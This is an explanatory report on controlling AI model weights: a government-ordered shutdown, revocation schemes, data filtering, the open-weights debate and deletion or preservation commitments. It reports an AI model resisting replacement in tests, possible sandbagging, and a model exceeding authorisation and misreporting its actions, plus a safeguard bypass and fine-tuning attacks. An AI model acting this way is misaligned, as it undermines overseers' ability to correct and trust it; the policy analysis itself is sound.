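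In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's planned open-weight model to allow more safety testing, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, because anyone would be able to modify the published weights. They concluded that even this version did not reach the level the company classes as high risk.

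### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

A government can switch off a model quickly if the public has access only through the developer's service. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

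On Friday 12 June, government officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone, within hours according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

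David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. After further tests, it reported that every model it had tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code.

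The order was also legally unusual. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter required a licence for the two models themselves rather than for particular outputs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never treated remote use of a model as an export. In three earlier opinions, the department had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The order had its effect because it covered remote use. A rule that covered only the weights would hardly have affected ordinary users, because Anthropic never sends them the weights, and would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff.

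Anthropic kept the weights throughout. The company restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same model with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Training a replacement model would have taken months. When Anthropic objected in June to "recalling a commercial model", it meant withdrawing access, since no outside copies came back to it and neither of its announcements mentions deleting anything.

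The government could also restore access selectively. On 26 June it let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 remained off. This was possible because a few companies controlled all the machines that ran the model. Rozenshtein writes that the weights of such a model never leave Anthropic's servers. That is a slight simplification, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services and may have held copies in their own data centres. But these companies were known, bound by contracts and had a strong interest in obeying the law. If someone had stolen the weights on 11 June, the order would not have affected the thief's copy.

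### Weights that need permission to run

Engineers have tried to give developers similar control over models that run on other people's machines. The best-developed approach uses protected hardware, meaning chips that keep data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Nvidia has offered such a mode since the H100. A developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer only the encrypted file.
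2. The customer's chip signs a statement of what software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Engineers call this step remote attestation.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and the software. If both are acceptable, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, runs the model and releases only the answers.

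To revoke the model, the developer stops sending the key. This is cryptographic erasure applied to a file the customer holds. If keys expire after 24 hours, every customer's copy stops working within a day of the decision. To enforce the expiry, the chip needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back, or it has to contact the developer's server regularly. An outage at the developer would then shut down its customers too.

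The customer also has the machine itself and as much time as they like to attack it. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment that costs under $1,000. They used it to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. The developer's server then sends the decryption key to software that saves the weights to disk. Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against this kind of physical attack.

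An attacker who extracts the weights from one encrypted copy can publish them for anyone to use. If 1,000 customers hold encrypted copies and each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of having its weights extracted, the chance of at least one extraction is about 63%. The developer could then still cut off customers who rely on the encrypted copies, but not people using the leaked weights. Protected hardware is therefore more promising for a few closely supervised data centres than for general distribution.

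A 2024 proposal called OML (open, monetisable and loyal) would let anyone download a model and run it locally, but every use would need the owner's authorisation. The user's computer would calculate a fingerprint of the question and send it to the owner, who would return a digital signature. The model's answers would be useless unless it received a valid signature with the question. The owner would not see the question and could end a user's access by refusing to sign.

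It is difficult to tie the signature to the model so that nobody can separate them. If the program only checks the signature before it runs the weights, a programmer can delete the check. The OML paper considers disguising the program's workings, using protected hardware and computing on encrypted data. A determined attacker can usually work out a disguised program, protected hardware has the weakness just described, and computing on encrypted data is far too slow for a large model.

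The first practical version is designed only to detect users who break their agreement with the model's owner. The owner trains the model to give particular answers to a set of secret questions, which serve as its fingerprints. If a suspicious online service gave the expected answers, that would show it is running the model. A user who has broken the agreement could lose a deposit. That risk might discourage a business that sells access to the model, but the questions would not reveal someone who runs it privately, and the penalty would do little to deter a criminal who never paid a deposit.

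TaylorMLP, another scheme from 2024, changes the form of the weights instead. It replaces some of the numbers in each layer with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a function g near a point a:

g(x) ≈ g(a) + g′(a)(x − a) + ½g″(a)(x − a)² + …

Instead of the original weights, the user gets the coefficients, which are enough to calculate the layer's output. More terms make the approximation more accurate but take longer to compute, so the model runs several times slower than the original. The owner can let people try the slow version while selling the fast one.

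In 2025 other researchers recovered parameters from weights that TaylorMLP had transformed. The coefficients are derived from the original weights and must carry enough information to reproduce the layer's behaviour, so an attacker can try to work backwards from them. Even if the transformation had been secure, TaylorMLP would not have made the model revocable, because its user has a slow model that works without permission and that the owner cannot switch off.

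All these designs require that usable weights never appear unprotected on a machine the holder controls. If they do even once, the holder can save an ordinary file and ignore later changes to keys or permissions. Even a holder who never sees the weights may be able to imitate the model by training another one on its answers. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the reasons people want open weights. Researchers who want to examine a model's internal calculations, and businesses that want to adapt it freely, need the weights that these designs hide.

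### Making a permanent copy less dangerous

A developer that cannot recall a copy can still influence what the copy can do. Most developers train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can reverse this with fine-tuning, and several hundred steps or fewer have consistently been enough. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to make it accessible again.

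*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model never trained on a subject would resist tampering longer. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, so that the study would not teach anyone to make a weapon.

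The researchers searched for the documents using a list of technical terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology papers. About 91% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The researchers could then run a small classifier on the rest to select which to remove, which added less than 1% to the computation for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term list, or about 8% of the main collection. This removed many harmless texts, which they preferred to missing dangerous ones.

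The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added to finished models for comparison. The group saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, partly prevented this. But none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt. The models were also weak, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a much more capable model would behave. The unfiltered model was trained only until it answered half of the public benchmark's questions correctly, when guessing would have got a quarter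 right.

The 300 million tokens used in ten thousand steps are only about 0.05% of the number the model was originally trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes close to ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The attacker also needs suitable text and the skill to fine-tune a model, which may be harder to obtain than the money.

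Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict things like how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the models trained without them on the viral proteins they had left out. The table shows how much computation it took to restore the lost performance at predicting missing parts of viral sequences. The costs assume $4 an hour for an H100.

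| Parameters | Computation to restore performance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ calculations | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ | $47 to $79 |

Restoring a larger model costs more, which is encouraging. If the cost kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This estimate is only rough, because it extrapolates the trend more than 300-fold and to a different kind of model. That cost would deter some individuals but hardly a government or a well-funded criminal group, and it is tiny compared with the cost of training.

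Filtering also affected some viruses much more than others. In the largest model, the retrovirus family accounted for about 78% of the lost performance on viral sequences. Filtering hardly changed the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in the family that includes influenza. A developer could therefore measure a large average effect while the model remained almost as good with a virus the developer particularly wanted to exclude.

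Some researchers are more optimistic about how well developers can resist attackers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents filtering as safer than the current safeguards for finished models, and describes restoring the filtered knowledge as "quite expensive for an adversary". This is compatible with the figures from Maiwald and colleagues, because undoing filtering costs far more than undoing refusal training but can still be affordable. The filtering paper also suggests that a company with a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users. A leak of the filtered version would then do less damage, but the company would have to guard the complete one as carefully as before.

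Developers may be able to raise the price further by making the model actively worse at the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps of gradient ascent on text about the subject. Gradient ascent is the usual training step with its sign reversed, so it increases the model's errors:

w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w

The experiments used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With this method, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. If the same factor applied to the attack that costs about $50, it would cost about $1,000. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at other text, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

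Filtering also has political risks. *Position* (2026), whose full title calls alignment methods a "censor's toolkit", warns that a government or company could use the same filters to remove historical events or unwelcome viewpoints. Someone who manipulated public data could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The objection is stronger for models that better resist fine-tuning, because users would find it harder to restore censored knowledge. The dispute is partly about who chooses what to filter, and publishing a list of the removed material would let outsiders judge whether a filter removed more than weapons information.

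### The dispute over open release

If weights cannot be recalled and filtering only makes misuse harder, that may be a reason not to publish powerful models at all. Whether to publish them became an urgent question in Washington in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the leading American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

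Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 also prompted American companies to defend open weights. Twenty-five of them signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by early August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

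The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Start-ups and universities can build on a good model without paying to train one, and customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories also expect open models to improve security, because more people can inspect them for flaws and because attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which thieves could breach or which could go wrong without outsiders noticing.

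The shutdown of Fable 5 gave this argument some force. Customers who had built their work around the model lost access to it in one evening because of a dispute they had no part in. Nobody can do that to a business that has the weights on its own computers, and for such a customer, this protection from recall is a large part of the value of open weights. Willison regards the letter as a reasonable response to the danger of government restrictions after what happened to Fable 5.

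Anthropic did not sign. Constantin accuses it of inconsistency, because in June it made much the same argument on its own behalf when the government withdrew its model. The accusation has some merit, since Anthropic had complained that a minor flaw did not justify withdrawing a widely used product. But Anthropic could switch its model off during the dispute and back on afterwards. A company that had published the weights could not have offered the government that compromise.

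Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a company statement. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. Amodei still considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, because their developers cannot withdraw them and cannot easily monitor their use or maintain safeguards. He would therefore require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

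The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories have a plausible case in software, because a company that finds a flaw can often fix it within days and send the fix to every user. Amodei doubts that this holds in biology, where an attacker might use a capable model to quickly make a dangerous virus from easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. If he is right, a single rule for all open weights would be too crude, because a model's hacking abilities could be safe to release even when its knowledge of viruses is not.

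Mandatory testing would not fully solve the problem either, because tests can miss an ability that somebody discovers months later. They can also miss ways around a model's safeguards. The Amazon researchers found a bypass within days of a release that Anthropic and outside groups had tested for thousands of hours. After such a discovery, the developer of a hosted model can add a classifier or withdraw access, but the developer of an open model can only publish a safer version and hope that people choose it. This is a reason to demand a wider margin of safety before publishing weights, and to include in testing the kind of fine-tuning an attacker would do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

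The benefit to a government of keeping one model closed also depends on which other models are public. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to twelve months, and Maiwald and colleagues now put the gap at a few months. If a foreign developer is about to publish a model with the same dangerous ability, an American company that withholds its own delays the danger only briefly. Amodei accepts that tests would have to apply worldwide to work, with China taking part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China has its own reasons to fear them.

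## Company promises to delete weights and promises to keep them

When a hosted model turns out to be dangerous after its release, the developer can withdraw it within hours but must then decide what to do with the weights. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to deleting weights it could not protect, and since November 2025 the company has also promised to keep the weights of every model it releases. Both promises were written and voluntary, and the company has since dropped the first and added an exception to the second.

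### From considering deletion to promising it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) distinguished the risks of people using a powerful model from the risks of "merely possessing" one. A thief might steal the weights, or the model might escape while the company's own staff were using it. Cutting off customers does little to prevent theft or escape, since both remain possible as long as the weights exist.

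The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, including the ASL-3 tier that Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic promised to have the security for each level ready before it trained a model that needed it. But nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until training is over, so the company planned to test models along the way, each time their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computation that would have produced the same abilities without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic meant the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning level at one test, and by the next its effective compute would be:

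4 × C/6 ≈ 0.67C

Here C is the effective compute at which the model becomes dangerous, so training would stop at two-thirds of C. If the warning actually came at C/3, the model could reach 1.33C before anyone noticed.

Under the policy, if a model had already passed the next safety level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would then meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights, so the policy did not commit the company to deletion. If a model already on the market proved more capable than the tests had suggested, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses. The policy did not mention deleting a model in that situation.

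In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one subject area to establish the sixfold margin meant to prevent an overshoot, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods. It considered the risk minimal because model abilities were growing fairly smoothly, and it dropped the fixed margin from the next version of the policy.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May, had firmer wording on deletion. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not provide immediately, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw a model it could not deploy safely and might bring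 it back later. For a model it could not store securely, Anthropic promised, "we will delete model weights".

Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions rarely, because the temporary measures would usually be available. That is plausible, since a company that can erase a file can normally move it somewhere safer instead. But moving the weights to an isolated network protects them only if the company also deletes every copy outside that network, which requires almost the same search through checkpoints and backups as complete deletion.

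The clause was also narrow. It referred only to ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 in the same month. From then on, the clause would have mattered mainly if those safeguards had lapsed or fallen short. The duty to delete did not cover models that might need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

Outsiders could read this promise but had little means of checking it. The clause required the chief executive and the responsible officer to share any plan for temporary measures with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's directors, but not with the public. The 2023 version would at least have required Anthropic to update its published policy after an overshoot, which might have alerted an attentive reader.

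### What the 2026 rewrite left

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has no clause on deleting weights. Version 3.4 (2026), in force from 8 July, has none either. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and does not list the removal of the deletion clause.

Anthropic loosened its commitments on the grounds that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This argument is a better reason to loosen a promise to pause training than a promise to delete weights. A company that deletes one poorly protected model can go on training others once its security improves,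 and a stolen model adds to the danger unless the thief could get an equally capable one elsewhere.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version requires a delay in narrower circumstances. One is that Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Another is that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

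The rewrite did give outsiders some more information. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and under certain conditions it must have an outside organisation review the report. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. But the risk reports need only cover models in use by the public or, in some cases, by the company's staff. They need not cover a model that Anthropic has withdrawn but still stores, even if it withdrew the model because it was dangerous, so the requirement leaves out much of what the 2023 policy meant by the risk of possessing a model.

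### The promise to preserve

On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep rather than delete the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it deploys for "significant internal use" from that date on. Anthropic gave four reasons for the promise.

The first reason is safety, as Anthropic hopes that models will resist retirement less if it does not mean deletion. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes took harmful actions when testers left it no other option. Anthropic also wants to spare users the loss of a model they value and to let researchers compare old models with new ones. Finally, models might have experiences or preferences that matter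 morally, which the company calls its most speculative reason.

Storing a model's weights costs little compared with serving the model. Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. At $60 per terabyte, disk space for five copies each of 50 two-terabyte models would cost $30,000, though guarding those copies for decades would cost far more.

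The announcement contained no exceptions. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. In it, Anthropic restates the promise as holding "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. The company also adds a promise to look for a way to preserve the weights if it ceases to exist. A new custodian would need both the means to protect them and a reason to honour the promise.

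### Häggström's objection

The strongest published criticism of promises to keep weights concerns a model that should not be kept. Olle Häggström's *On model weight preservation* accepts that Anthropic has a considerable case for keeping weights, but imagines that a new Claude model has been deployed for some time before anyone discovers that it has an extremely dangerous ability, such as building biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Tests before release might not have caught it. Häggström points out that people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform in tests.

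Anthropic would then have to shut the model down quickly, and Häggström suggests that its data centres should have sprinklers filled with petrol. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Anthropic ought then to break its promise to keep them. Häggström concludes that if such a case is plausible, the company should not have made the promise.

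He also rejects Anthropic's safety reason. He argues that if people adopt a policy because an AI system might otherwise react dangerously, they should never have developed and deployed that system. This is a fair criticism of the decision to build such a model, but it gives little guidance to a company that already has one and must decide how to treat it.

The longer a model is stored, the greater the chance that it will be stolen. If the chance of theft were 1% a year, the chance of theft within 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 3%. The harm a thief could do might shrink over the same period. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model might move to a lower safety level if defences against biological or computer attacks improved. Häggström's argument is therefore most persuasive in the first years after a dangerous ability is discovered, when defences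 are weak. A commenter on his essay suggested keeping such a model offline for study and setting a date for its permanent deletion.

The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 began much like Häggström's scenario. Anthropic largely fixed the model's problem within three weeks, but a rule requiring deletion after every alarming discovery would have destroyed the model. Häggström asks for deletion only if the danger is severe enough, so the hard part is deciding quickly, on incomplete evidence, whether it is.

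*Model weight preservation*, an essay from the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, calls his concern "fairly compelling" and offers a partial defence of Anthropic. A developer might want to make deals with a model whose goals differ from its own, for instance by promising to preserve the model in return for cooperation. The essayist doubts that anyone would believe an unconditional promise, and expects one with stated safety exceptions to be more credible.

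That reply answers Häggström's conclusion that Anthropic should have made no promise, but it works less well for the promise as it now stands. "Extreme cases" could include a model that can design biological weapons, but the constitution's only example is a legal duty, and the passage doesn't say who decides. The deletion clauses at least identified the officials responsible. Users and models could better predict what Anthropic would do if it named the dangers that count, said who judges them and required isolation before deletion.

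### Whether stored weights preserve anyone

Anthropic's welfare reason assumes that a model might be, or might support, what philosophers call a moral patient, a being that matters morally for its own sake. *Model weight preservation* takes that possibility seriously but argues that keeping a file would probably not help the being survive.

The essayist compares keeping weights to storing a person's DNA and later using it to create people with exactly the same genes, who lead happy lives. The original person would still be dead, and the new people's happiness would not make up for anything that person had suffered. Weights differ from DNA because they encode most of a model's psychology as well as a plan for building it. The essayist replies that if someone in a distant galaxy happened to have the same genes and psychology as you, that person's survival would not mean that you had survived.

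The value of keeping weights depends on what the moral patient would be. If it is the model in the abstract, which exists as long as at least one machine holds the weights, then storing a file preserves it, though the DNA comparison suggests that this is not what matters in survival. If it is a particular piece of hardware running the model, Anthropic would have to stop reusing its chips for newer models in order to preserve every moral patient. The essayist asked three chatbots to compare the costs. They estimated that storing one set of weights would cost less than $100 a year and that keeping all the hardware would cost a million to 100 million times as much. These are only guesses, but even if they are far off, keeping the hardware would still be much more expensive.

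A third candidate is a single conversation, which may pass through several machines. If ten machines each produced part of it and nine no longer exist, saving the tenth would hardly save the conversation. Keeping a file does more for survival on a view that ties survival to copying. When engineers copy weights from one machine to another, the first machine's weights cause the second to have the same psychology, so the second might continue the first. But copying creates many separate lines of copies, and a stored file continues only the line it came from.

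These doubts also weaken the safety reason. A capable model might work through the same arguments and not find stored weights reassuring. Developers could train models to believe that preservation guarantees their survival, but the essayist considers this brittle and unwise, since an intelligent system might realize the belief is unfounded and treat the people who instilled it as adversaries. Asking models about their preferences might be more useful. Anthropic already promises to interview models before retiring them and to keep the record with the weights, and the essayist suggests adding questions about preservation. In the essayist's conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such answers are weak evidence of what a model wants, because they can change with the wording of the question.

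The online post *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* welcomes Anthropic's promise and expresses hope that other companies will make it too. It argues that if each conversation might involve a separate conscious being, the company should also save the conversations so that someone could resume them later. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who recommended storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced AI systems and suggested that perhaps 0.1% of the budget for running them would be reasonable. The text needs little space. At four bytes per token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 kilobytes, so one terabyte holds 25 million of them. Privacy is a harder problem, since users can delete their conversations and may have good reasons to want them gone.

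If the essayist is right, deleting a stored model would do less harm to any moral patient than Anthropic's promise implies. The main reasons to keep the weights would then be the benefits to users and research and the ability to correct a mistake. The essayist still favours preservation as a precedent, partly because avoiding irreversible actions is a good habit to establish before models become more capable and such actions matter more.

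### Which models fell under both promises

Anthropic's promise to preserve weights overlapped with version 2.2 of its scaling policy for 112 days, from 4 November 2025 to 24 February 2026. The table shows which models each covered.

| Model | Delete if Anthropic could not secure it | Preserve for the company's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and unreleased models with little internal use | Yes | No |
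| Unreleased models in significant internal use | Yes | Yes, for use from November 2025 on |
| Publicly released models | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic could easily have kept both promises for a model in the first row. For a released model that it could not secure even on an isolated network, it would have had to break one. Anthropic did not say in its November announcement which promise took priority. The exception in the constitution, which came in January, would have allowed deletion if Anthropic considered the case extreme. A conflict was unlikely in practice because the ASL-3 controls had been in place since May 2025.

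Anthropic's written promises no longer contradict each other, because only the promise to preserve weights remains. Anthropic can still delete a model under the exception in its constitution, but it has no published rule on when it must. It could restore such a rule and still preserve nearly every model by promising to keep weights in ordinary storage while that is safe, isolate them if it is not, and delete them only if isolation also fails. This would combine version 2.2 with the constitution's exception.

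A promise to preserve a released model can limit what a company achieves by deleting a related unreleased model. If Anthropic deleted Claude Mythos 5 as too dangerous but honoured its promise to keep Claude Fable 5, which shares the same underlying model, it would still have most of what made Mythos dangerous.

### Checking that a model still exists

A promise to keep weights is much easier to check than a promise to delete them, because one surviving copy is enough to show that the company kept its promise. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still reach the model through the company's website and others can apply for API access. Anyone who saved the model's answers from 2024 can compare them with new ones. Close agreement would be good evidence that the model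 still exists, though small changes to the weights might go unnoticed.

Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every retired model, and most people have no way to tell whether the weights of an unavailable one still exist. An auditor could find out without receiving a copy. On the day of release, the auditor would choose, say, 20 random keys and use a trusted machine at the developer's site to calculate an answer for each:

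a = H(k, W)

Here k is a key, W is the weights file and H is a hash function. The auditor takes away the keys and answers but not the weights. Each year the auditor sends the developer one unused key and asks for the answer. The developer can calculate it in minutes or hours, but only if it still has the entire file. The auditor would not need new keys for 20 years.

The November announcement does not provide for such a test. Even if a developer passed one, that would not show how many copies of the weights it has or how well it guards them.

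### A cancelled release and a base model kept for later

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept the underlying model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. The company expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in carrying out tasks without human help. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards.

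*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two evaluations in which the new model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is harder to supervise than one with either fault alone.

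The cancellation kept the public from using GPT-6.1 Astra but did not undo its training. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety problems. A base model is what the first and usually largest stage of training produces, before developers train it to behave as a product. Keeping it saves the company from repeating that stage.

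Whether this is prudent depends on where the fault came from. If the later stages of training made the model deceptive, OpenAI could return to the base model and redo those stages differently. If the tendency came from the base model, later versions might inherit it or learn to hide it. The reported failures concern the model's behavior, which further training can change. But a dangerous ability would probably remain in the base model however OpenAI trained the finished product. For this reason, Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for assessing models at every stage of training, including before they had learned to refuse harmful requests.

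Outsiders could see that no product called GPT-6.1 Astra appeared, but not whether OpenAI's staff went on using the model, how many copies the company kept, or which base model a later product came from. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that the public has to take the company's word for what happens next, and calls for rules that would let governments assess models before release. Government testers can already examine some of the results. The UK AI Security Institute found that the released GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Testers could run similar trials on a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra to find out whether it still exceeds its instructions or misreports its actions, but they would need access to OpenAI's own records to learn what became of the cancelled version.

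## Legal orders and duties to destroy trained models

A company cannot drop a court's or regulator's order to delete a model the way it can drop its own promise. Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies agree to destroy models they had built with wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, after "disgorgement", the legal term for making a wrongdoer give up the profits of a wrong. South Korea's privacy regulator has used it too. The European Union has a different kind of rule for the most advanced models, under which developers agree to protect the weights until they are public or securely deleted.

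### What the FTC's orders required

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice of ordering companies to destroy trained models to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users to target political and commercial advertising. Two months before the order in that case, the FTC had fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google could keep an algorithm that the data had made more valuable.

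The next case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about their control over face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) of everyone who had not consented to them, and to destroy every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from Ever's users.

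The clause on models makes no exception for users who consented. A company can delete one person's face embedding and keep another's, but it cannot separate their contributions to a trained model in the same way. It would generally have to train a new model without the disputed data, which is often too expensive for a large model, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

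The order required Everalbum to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. For 20 years, the FTC can also demand further sworn reports and records within ten days, interview willing employees and pose as a customer. The order does not require an outside audit. It also has no clause on any models that Everalbum had already passed to others, although the company had also developed its face recognition software for business customers.

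In March 2022 a federal court approved a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. FTC chair Lina Khan, quoted in the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*, accused them of marketing a weight management service to children as young as eight and illegally collecting their health information. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and, according to the FTC, had 30 days to delete the data unless they notified the parents and obtained their consent. The settlement, as quoted in the law firm newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), also required them to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with the children's information.

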